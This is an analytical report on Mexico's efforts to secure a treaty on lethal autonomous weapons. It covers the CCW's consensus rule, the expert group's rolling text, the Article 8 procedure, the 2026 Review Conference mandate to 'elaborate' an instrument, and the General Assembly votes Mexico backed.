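# Mexico's push to move autonomous weapons treaty talks beyond the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

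## How an autonomous weapons treaty could be negotiated

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments have discussed rules for them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one objection can prevent treaty negotiations from starting. Mexico wants a treaty. It has criticised the Geneva forum and supported parallel work in the UN General Assembly and in Latin America, but in October 2026 it also co-sponsored a proposal to negotiate within the Geneva forum.

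In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC expects these weapons to cause more harm to civilians and soldiers and to make it difficult to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. But according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Russia, India and the United States argued in Geneva in July 2022 that autonomy in weapons can reduce civilian casualties, with Russia adding that a machine cannot panic.

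Most proposals for a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. It would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons may attack, and the area, duration and scale of their use. These rules would ban a drone that attacks people on its own but could allow a system that shoots down incoming missiles. States that accept this two-tier approach still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier. The text that diplomats have worked on in Geneva does not address anti-personnel systems, and *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls on negotiators to correct this omission.

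### The CCW and its consensus practice

The Geneva talks take place under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. It is a framework treaty whose own articles cover matters such as membership and amendment, while five annexed protocols restrict particular weapons. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The CCW has 128 states parties. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the talks, reminded diplomats in New York in 2025 that these include all the major military powers (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

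A state that joins the Convention chooses which of its protocols to accept. It must accept at least two and may add others at any time. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only those that have consented.

The parties to the Convention decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, but if one state objects, the proposal fails, however many others support it. The consensus requirement comes from the parties' practice and from the terms they set for particular bodies, as the word "consensus" does not appear in the Convention.

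The Convention's consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. In March 2022, Russia refused to accept the agenda of a five-day meeting on autonomous weapons, complaining that its representatives could not travel to Geneva. Delegates lost two days before they continued informally. In 2021, according to SIPRI, Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of a draft report, so the chair had to issue it as a personal summary.

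Together, these two features let one state prevent the other 127 from adopting a protocol, even if that state never intends to join it and would have no obligations under it.

### The expert group and the rolling text

The CCW's parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016, a Review Conference created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Review Conferences are the CCW's main decision-making meetings and are normally held every five years. The expert group is open to all parties and began work in 2017. The ICRC, non-governmental organisations and states outside the CCW can attend as observers.

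For years the group had mandates to consider and discuss. Its 2021 mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties gave it a stronger mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the 2023 meeting of the parties. The group had ten days of meetings a year and was to report to the seventh Review Conference in November 2026, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

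That formula is a compromise. "Elements" are material for an agreement, not yet its text, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. In den Bosch told the New York meeting that a legally binding instrument, which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had both called for, was beyond the group's mandate. The group therefore spent three years on wording without a negotiating mandate, meaning a decision instructing it to draft a treaty.

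The wording it worked on is the rolling text, which in den Bosch introduced in 2024 as his "best guess" at what the elements might look like and then revised between sessions. It had five parts, which delegates called boxes:

- a working characterisation of LAWS;
- the application of international humanitarian law;
- prohibitions and regulations;
- further measures;
- responsibility and accountability.

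Some of the disputes were about single words. In the March 2026 version, the chair restored "identify" alongside "select" and "engage" in the description of what an autonomous weapon does, because some delegations held that identifying a target and selecting it are separate steps. His explanation appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session. Other disputes were more substantive, such as how much human involvement is enough. In 2025 the chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would let the answer vary with the situation. The 2025 draft also contained possible limits on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and a requirement for some systems to destroy or deactivate themselves.

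Support for the text grew while the arguments continued. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, but its count is based on governments' public statements. The states' support for negotiating did not amount to agreement on the text's content. The chair had put the text forward on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", and that still applied when the group met for its last session, which ended with a report in September 2026.

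### Two routes inside the CCW

A treaty binds only the states that join it, regardless of who drafts it or how large a majority adopts it. The possible routes to a treaty differ in who can start negotiations, who can stop them, and who takes part.

The most familiar route is a new protocol to the Convention, negotiated under a mandate from a Review Conference. The parties would decide at the conference that the expert group or another body should draft the protocol. All parties may take part, and Article 8 of the Convention extends this right to every other state represented at a Review Conference that considers a new protocol. The decision to negotiate and the adoption of the final text both need consensus, so an opponent can object at either stage. The protocol would bind the states that consent to it once twenty have done so.

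States have added protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before, at Review Conferences or meetings of the parties. A model declaration published by the ICRC lists the protocols on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, and explosive remnants of war, adopted in 2003. In 2026 both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots urged states to use the same route for autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that the November conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

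The second route starts without consensus. Under Article 8(2) of the Convention, any party may at any time propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that existing protocols do not cover. It sends the proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty and handles notices under it as the Convention's depositary. The Secretary-General informs all the parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority agrees, including at least eighteen parties, he must convene one promptly and invite all states, including those outside the Convention. With 128 parties, 65 must agree, so failing to reply has the same effect as refusing.

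Diplomats disagreed over the threshold for calling a conference when they wrote the article. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) includes proposals by Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the drafting. One would have required the support of a majority of parties, but at least 18 and never more than 40. The final article kept the minimum but dropped the cap, which would have allowed 40 parties to call a conference today.

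Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties in August 2026 that were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, one more than a request for an Article 8 conference needs. But those governments have not necessarily agreed to such a conference, especially one that a major military power opposes. If two of them held back, the request would fail.

On the plainest reading of Article 8, the conference would need consensus to adopt a new protocol. The article contains no voting rule. It says that the conference "may agree" on protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The 1980 conference adopted the Convention and its first three protocols by consensus, according to the historical note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. A single objection could therefore block a new protocol, and because the conference is open to all states, such an objection could even come from a state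 that is not a party to the CCW.

A majority at an Article 8 conference could still argue for rules of procedure that allow a vote. The delegates of 1980 had failed to agree on a voting rule, so they reached consensus without having required it. De Icaza's draft of 25 September 1980 already contained the phrase "in the same manner as this Convention", more than two weeks before anyone could know how the conference would adopt the Convention. Its drafters are therefore unlikely to have meant a method that nobody had yet used.

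The argument is reasonable, but it would meet strong opposition. The same phrase in Article 8 governs protocols adopted at Review Conferences, where the parties work by consensus, and opponents would ask why it should have a different meaning a few lines earlier. None of the CCW's later protocols came out of an Article 8(2) conference, so no precedent settles the question. The safest conclusion is that 65 parties can open a negotiation over the others' objections but cannot count on adopting a protocol over them. If they did adopt one, it would bind consenting states on the same terms as any other CCW protocol.

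### Two routes outside it

The General Assembly can also convene a negotiation. A group of states submits a draft resolution to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The committee adopts the draft by majority vote before the full Assembly votes on it, and no single state can block it. All UN members may attend the conference that follows, which sets its own rules. The conference that produced the 2017 nuclear ban treaty required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, according to Human Rights Watch.

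General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so they cannot oblige governments to act. A resolution can set a UN conference in motion, but no state has to attend or join the resulting treaty, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 talks on a nuclear weapons ban. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and it enters into force under the conditions set in its text.

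Not every General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons mandates a negotiation. The New York meeting that in den Bosch addressed in 2025 was held under resolution 79/62, which provided for informal consultations. A state can vote for such consultations and still want the treaty to be negotiated in Geneva. The Assembly also endorsed the call for the conference that wrote the CCW.

Finally, states that want a treaty can call their own conference without a mandate from anyone else. The hosts decide whom to invite and on what terms, and the participants agree on a voting rule. For the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), states could take full part in the final talks only if they had first endorsed a declaration committing them to the goal. Both conferences had a two-thirds rule for matters of substance, but neither treaty needed a vote. Human Rights Watch, which wrote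 its 2022 study to persuade governments to move the talks out of the CCW, counts the entry condition as a strength because it means that all participants want a result. The condition also reduces the influence of the states with the most objections, which remain free to ignore the treaty. Mexico knows these methods well from belonging to the core groups of states behind the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear ban treaties.

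## What Mexico has said about the CCW and proposed within it

Despite that experience of other routes, Mexico took its own proposals on autonomous weapons to the CCW. In June 2021, it submitted a paper to the expert group with Brazil and Chile. The paper's title begins "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument", according to *Areas of Alignment* (2021) by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). This cautious wording described a framework that might lead to a treaty. The three governments introduced the paper on 5 August 2021 as a contribution to the group's work on "possible consensus recommendations".

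From late September to December 2021, Mexico made all its interventions jointly with Brazil and Chile, according to the speakers' lists in *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. Mexico also co-signed a paper with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Four of those six countries joined Mexico again in the treaty proposal of October 2026.

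Mexico was in the majority at the September and October 2021 session, where, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), most of the CCW's parties called for a new legally binding instrument and a smaller number replied that existing humanitarian law was enough.

### The draft of 2022

In August 2022, a year after the first paper, Mexico submitted a second, this time with Chile alone. Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) has a less cautious title than the first paper and contains draft prohibitions and regulations. It starts from the premise that existing law still applies but is insufficient. The rules on telling soldiers from civilians, keeping civilian harm in proportion and taking precautions all assume that a human makes a value judgement when force is used. If a machine selects the target, nobody makes that judgement at that moment.

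The draft would ban the development and use of three kinds of weapon:

- weapons that humans cannot control;
- weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for instance because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective;
- weapons whose effects humans cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law largely restates existing obligations. The other two would add new obligations that apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

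For the remaining systems, Chile and Mexico proposed duties for the human operator. The operator would have to limit the weapon's operation in space and time, know enough about the situation to approve where and how it operated, and prevent it from changing its mission without human approval. The operator would also have to supervise the weapon constantly and be able to interrupt it and switch it off. A drone that kept choosing targets after losing its radio link would not meet this requirement, but such drones are attractive to armies because radio links can be jammed.

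The standard for national weapons reviews was even stricter. Reviewers would have to refuse authorisation if they had "less than full certainty" about a weapon's reliability, its foreseeable effects and the limits on its targets. No test programme gives full certainty about how a weapon will behave in war. Read literally, the standard would therefore stop almost any complex weapon, so it is best read as an opening negotiating position.

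Chile and Mexico placed all of this "in the framework of the CCW". Their reasons for a treaty included serving the Convention's own purpose of continuing to develop the law on weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects, and avoiding a patchwork of national rules.

Chile and Mexico criticised the talks for leaving questions of international security, such as whether these weapons make it easier to start a war, "at the outskirts" of the debate, and for not giving ethics enough attention. They wanted the expert group to hold a joint session with the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, whose predecessor Christof Heyns had raised the subject in the Human Rights Council in 2013. They also listed work elsewhere, including a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, and warned that the CCW "does not operate in a vacuum" and should take account of what other bodies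 were doing if it was to remain relevant.

These are complaints about what the expert group discussed. The paper contains no objection to the consensus rule and no request to move the talks. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, looked at the same meetings in the same year and concluded that a treaty was unlikely to come out of the CCW because a few states had repeatedly blocked the majority's proposals. Mexico had as much reason for frustration. It had also joined 22 other delegations in a 2022 paper on the group's future work, which centered on the human element in the use of force (Argentina and 22 other states, 2022).

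### Ready to negotiate

By 2025 the expert group was considering the chair's rolling text, and Mexico's demand became more specific. Brazil spoke for 42 states, including Mexico, on 5 September, a date given by the campaign group Article 36. Of these states, 39 were parties to the CCW, including France, Germany and Pakistan. The other three, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, joined as observers.

Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) responded to the objection that delegates still disagreed about much of the text. The 42 states accepted that the text was "a work in progress" but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. They hoped to resolve the remaining differences before the group's mandate ran out, and to take any that were left into the negotiations.

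Brazil spoke of negotiating "an instrument" without specifying that it should be legally binding, so the statement left room for governments less committed to a treaty than Mexico. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the same text as a working paper, now on behalf of 42 parties and two observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa had dropped off. Even so, the 42 were just under a third of the CCW's parties.

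On 8 October, speaking for Mexico alone, Buenrostro Massieu (2025) told the First Committee in New York that states urgently needed a legally binding instrument "without delay or preconditions" (*Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*). The ambassador, who was then running Mexico's UN mission, welcomed the chair's elements as enough to begin negotiations.

The speech was full of impatience with disarmament diplomacy, but its complaints about deadlock concerned bodies other than the CCW. Buenrostro Massieu criticised the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva that also works by consensus, for its long inability to negotiate anything. Buenrostro Massieu also criticised the First Committee as a place where states traded accusations and explained why disarmament could not advance, which shows that Mexico did not think majority voting in New York would solve every problem.

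Two weeks later, Mexico's *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025) repeated that the outcome must be legally binding. It called the chair's document a solid basis "to fulfill the mandate of concluding an instrument". The mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so states that opposed a treaty could fairly reply that they had never agreed to conclude one. Mexico again did not criticize the CCW, but it regretted that several states were withdrawing from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, both of which were negotiated outside the CCW.

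Mexico also answered the argument that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by choosing targets more accurately. It told the First Committee in 2025 that this reasoning amounted to a more efficient militarisation, when governments should be trying to prevent conflicts. This is a moral objection to what the technology is for, and it leaves open whether more accurate targeting would spare civilians, as Russia, India and the United States had argued in Geneva.

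Voluntary standards would probably not satisfy Mexico either. In a submission to the UN on military AI, Mexico argued that the popular term "responsible" should not be read as tacit acceptance of autonomous military capabilities while clear international law was missing. It said responsibility had to be tied to legality and accountability.

### What the expert group's report left out

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch presented it to the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the speeches, but it is a machine-made transcript, so its wording may not be exact.

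In its report, the group characterised lethal autonomous weapons, which delegates had failed to do for years. It affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and included a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, along with measures to reduce risk and keep humans accountable. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

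The report omitted much of what treaty supporters wanted. Brazil complained that it had weaker language on prohibitions and no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, which had appeared in all the earlier versions of the rolling text. Ireland regretted the removal of passages on ethics and on legal reviews of weapons after modification. Norway regretted the removal of a requirement for human authorisation when a system's mission or targets change materially. States also disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain thought it did, while Cuba listed the approach among the omissions.

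Mexico's list was similar. It would have liked a stronger result on accountability and on traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a particular target. It also wanted a clearer definition of human judgment and control, better guarantees that the systems would be predictable, and firmer provisions on preventing bias. According to Norway, the report did mention bias, so Mexico's regret was that the provisions were not stronger. The ICRC made a similar complaint about human control, saying that the report restated general principles and gave developers and users of the weapons little specific guidance.

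Mexico argued that the differences did not reduce the value of the work, because they showed that states had already identified the matters that needed regulation. Its delegate told the meeting, "The time has come to move from deliberation to negotiation." Mexico asked the Review Conference for a clear mandate to draft an international instrument with prohibitions and regulations, rather than another cycle of discussion on the same issues.

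The United States drew the opposite conclusion from the same gaps. Its delegate said the group "simply needs more time" on questions such as how existing law applies and when modified systems need a new review. The United States wanted a multiyear mandate, with more sessions and technical subgroups.

Which reading is right depends on why the passages were removed. Austria blamed far-reaching changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, says it was the American and Russian delegations that weakened the text. Predictability and traceability had been in every draft since 2024, so lack of time is a poor explanation for their removal. The American argument is stronger on modified systems. France, which was willing to accept a negotiating mandate, also listed legal reviews of such systems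 among the subjects experts still had to examine in depth.

Mexico was more cautious than some of its partners about the choice of forum. Panama doubted that the expert group was worth keeping if it could only repeat old discussions, proposed limiting any such meetings to five days, and raised Article 8 as another option. Mexico called the Review Conference a chance to show that the CCW could respond boldly to new technology. It criticized the effects of seeking consensus, observing that delegates had discarded important elements "in trying to garner a consensus", but immediately afterwards asked for negotiations within the CCW, which requires consensus.

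### From a one-year treaty plan to "elaborate"

In October 2026 Mexico turned the demand into a formal proposal with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama. As Løvold describes it, the seven countries wanted an expert group, open to all, to negotiate a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. The group would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, while the old group met for ten days a year. It would send a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later in 2027.

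The proposal listed no prohibitions and included no way around the consensus rule. It would have required negotiators to build on the September report, including the elements Mexico had found inadequate, so the seven would have had to get the lost passages restored during the talks.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the Review Conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower version, with fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that this delayed the deadline by a year. The proposal still called for the group to negotiate and produce a draft protocol, which mattered most to Mexico.

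Russia had already told the Preparatory Committee that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that states should decide how to keep these weapons under human control, and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". The United States was more flexible about the work and spoke of what developing an instrument would require. But according to Løvold, it shared Russia's preference for voluntary guidelines over a protocol.

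Russia blocked the agenda when the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. The fullest account of what followed is in Løvold's *Spoiler Alert*, an openly pro-treaty newsletter published by Lex International. Much of the bargaining was private, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

Early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028. Only about a dozen states supported the kind of one-year deadline that Mexico and its partners had asked for, so the seven had already lost on speed when the debate over law began. By Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" had been added as an alternative to "protocol".

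On Friday the treaty supporters began to make concessions on legal form. The text first provided for a "framework protocol", a term that few in the room seemed able to explain, and then simply a protocol. The protocol was then replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was later dropped. Under the draft at about two in the morning on Saturday, the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

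Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

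Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible and concludes that they got what they wanted, but attributes the specific objections in the last hours to Russia. That conclusion also seems too strong, because Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, and the new group is supposed to write an instrument, which the parties could still adopt as a binding protocol.

The mandate differs modestly from earlier ones. The words "elaborate, by consensus" date from 2021, but the group must now produce an instrument, not just measures or elements. Compared with Mexico's September request, the mandate provides for drafting but omits the word "negotiation", any commitment to prohibitions, and the binding form that Mexico had called essential in 2025.

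One objection can still block a treaty, either while the group is drafting it or when the parties decide whether to adopt it as a protocol. Løvold ends by telling states that are serious about the problem to pursue binding rules elsewhere. This advice goes further than anything Mexico had asked for in its proposals to the CCW.

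## The regional communiqués and General Assembly resolutions Mexico backed

By the time the Review Conference met, Mexico had supported work outside the CCW for more than three years, first in Latin America and then in the General Assembly. The resulting texts are not binding, but they gave states that are not party to the CCW a say.

### Belén and Santo Domingo

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments, including Mexico's, adopted the Belén Communiqué. They stressed the importance of meaningful human control and committed to promoting urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Chile and Mexico had proposed the same two-tier approach to the expert group six months earlier.

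The governments left the forum open, so they could honour this commitment by asking for a CCW protocol in Geneva, as Mexico later did, or by working for a treaty elsewhere. Mexico's support for the communiqué therefore shows that it wanted negotiations soon, but not that it wanted to move the talks out of the CCW.

A month later, the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo adopted a special communiqué that repeated the call for a binding treaty. The summit's 22 members are 19 Latin American countries plus Spain, Portugal and Andorra, so the communiqué added three European countries to the Latin American position. It also ranked higher than a conference document because it came from heads of state and government.

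Communiqués like these are policy statements that parliaments do not ratify, and a later government can abandon them without legal consequences. A First Committee vote in November 2025 is a rough measure of how well the Ibero-American position had lasted, although it concerned a different text. According to the roll call in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), 18 of the 22 countries voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, and Bolivia and Venezuela, which had sponsored the draft, did not vote. Argentina, which had changed government in December 2023, also voted against the paragraph on future negotiations.

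So the communiqué was a fairly good guide to what most of its supporters would do, though a poor one for Argentina under a new president. Campaigners value such texts mainly for bringing more countries into the debate. Stop Killer Robots (2025) praised the declarations from Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa for helping to move the subject "beyond the CCW talks in Geneva". Mexico has used the communiqués more modestly, as support for a treaty it was still seeking in Geneva as well.

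### Four resolutions in four years

Austria led the drafting of the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the First Committee has adopted a text on them every year since. The table gives the committee's votes, taken from Computer Weekly for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024, the United Nations roll call for 2025 and Løvold for 2026.

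| Year | Resolution | For–against–abstaining | States against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | Views on the subject, for a report |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the expert group's elements |
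| 2026 | Draft L.37 | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations in the CCW |

The number of supporters hardly changed over the four years, but the requests became stronger. In 2023 the Assembly asked governments for their views, and by 2026 the committee was asking the CCW's parties to negotiate. India voted against the 2023 text but for the 2025 one. The United States and Israel, which had not opposed the 2024 resolution, voted against both later texts.

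### Asking for views: resolution 78/241

The first resolution built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in the First Committee in 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Mexico voted in favour. The Assembly stressed an urgent need to address concerns about autonomous weapons, but it did not open negotiations or create a new body. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them, and it put the subject on its own agenda for the following year.

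According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Russia's delegate complained that even this text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW. Russia also announced separate votes against several paragraphs, including the third. In the adopted resolution, that paragraph asks the Secretary-General to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. Russia was thus objecting to wider consultation as well as to a rival negotiation, which the resolution did not propose.

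The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88), published in July 2024, reproduces 43 replies from individual states and two joint replies. Mexico submitted its own reply and a joint one with the 21 other Ibero-American countries. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel also replied, so the report includes more than the views of treaty supporters.

The report summarises the replies without naming the states behind each view. Some governments considered an agreed definition useful for further work. Several others thought negotiations could start without an exact definition, since states could settle one while drafting specific prohibitions. Mexico made a similar argument in Geneva two years later.

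On human control, the report lists things that states wanted people to keep in their hands:

- enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with the law;
- the power to limit its tasks and targets, and how long, where and on what scale it operates;
- the ability to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off.

Much of this was already in the 2022 draft by Chile and Mexico. Several states added that a person's involvement should not count if it makes no real difference to how the weapon selects or attacks a target. This would presumably rule out an operator who approves every target a machine proposes without time to check any of them.

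But other replies were less favorable to a treaty. One view was that a single standard of human control would be inappropriate, and another was that humanitarian concerns alone were not enough to justify restrictions. For most positions, the report does not identify which governments held them or how many did.

Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many of the replies also expressed frustration that the expert group had made no notable progress after years of discussion. The next resolution gave those governments another forum for talks.

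### Two days in New York: resolution 79/62

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Mexico again voted in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) presented the record number of votes as evidence of an urgent need to open treaty negotiations. The vote was weaker evidence than the article suggested, because the resolution provided only for informal consultations, which a government could support while opposing a treaty.

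At least 96 states took part in the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). The purpose was to cover more subjects than the expert group did and to include delegations not represented in Geneva. Most participating states favoured a legally binding instrument, and several wanted to ban weapons that can target people. This majority is not a reliable measure of opinion among all UN members, because Reaching Critical Will itself supports a treaty and states with little interest in one had less reason to speak.

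Mexico was one of the more active delegations at the 2025 consultations in New York. The speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) show that it spoke five times, once on the Secretary-General's report and once in each of the sessions on law, security, technology and ethics. Chile and Mexico had wanted the expert group to take ethics and security more seriously, and in New York each topic had its own session.

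Mexico did not speak in the session with the expert group's chair, where the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel spoke, or in the session on regional conferences, where Costa Rica and Chile did. The major military powers' attendance matters more than Mexico's silence in these sessions. Russia sent delegates even though it had voted against holding the consultations. Informal consultations could attract these states partly because the talks could not end in a treaty.

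### The Secretary-General's deadline

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons, and Guterres urged states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. Both spoke at the opening of the New York consultations, where several participants supported the 2026 deadline.

The two leaders renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reported that Guterres, in a video message to the Review Conference that November, urged governments to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He had wanted the negotiations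 finished by the end of that year, then about six weeks away, but they had not begun, and a Secretary-General cannot order governments to negotiate.

### Backing the expert group: the 2025 resolution

Stop Killer Robots had hoped the New York meeting would lead to another meeting and a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The resolution that followed was more cautious. Mexico was one of the 21 original sponsors of the draft, L.41, along with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand. By the time of the vote, the draft had 31 sponsors. The same six countries, together with Panama, would propose treaty negotiations in Geneva a year later.

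The adopted text, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), strongly supports the CCW. The Assembly praises the expert group's "ongoing and valuable work" and calls the chair's rolling text a significant milestone. It notes the Secretary-General's call for a treaty, but also his remark that the work in the CCW is moving in the right direction. It encourages more states to join the Convention and calls on the parties to complete the elements of an instrument within the expert group's mandate, "with a view to future negotiations".

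In 2025 Mexico supported discussions in New York while still wanting the CCW to succeed. It sponsored a resolution that asked the CCW to finish its work, which a government trying to move the talks out of Geneva would have had little reason to do. Russia's 2023 charge that the General Assembly was undermining the CCW is hard to apply to this resolution.

Mexico also had to accept compromises. The resolution recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, an idea Mexico criticised in the First Committee that same autumn. The draft of 14 October had affirmed that international criminal law, which prosecutors rely on to hold individuals responsible for war crimes, applies to autonomous weapons. The final version mentions humanitarian and human rights law but omits criminal law.

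The committee voted separately on several paragraphs. The paragraph on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" received 135 votes in favour and 5 against, with 13 abstentions. Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Eight states that supported the resolution as a whole, including India, Japan and South Korea, abstained. The full resolution received 156 votes in favour, but the gap between the two totals exaggerates the disagreement because 16 fewer states voted on the paragraph.

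The United States voted for the paragraph that encouraged states to continue their exchanges. It was the only country to vote against the paragraph that welcomed the New York consultations, and it also opposed keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. These positions suggest that Washington was willing to keep talking but objected to a continuing role for New York and to a commitment to negotiate in Geneva.

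The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect what the campaign saw as the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently, and regretted that it provided for no further consultations. The sponsors could have asked for consultations, since a majority had approved them the year before, but chose to support the expert group through the last year of its mandate.

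### Asking for negotiations: the 2026 vote

After the expert group reported in September 2026, the First Committee urged the CCW's parties on 29 October to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering these weapons, as Løvold reported. In 2025, negotiations had been only a prospect for some later date. The committee addressed its request to the CCW, where Mexico and its six partners had proposed negotiations earlier that month, and did not offer to convene a conference itself. The word "instrument" left open whether the result should be legally binding.

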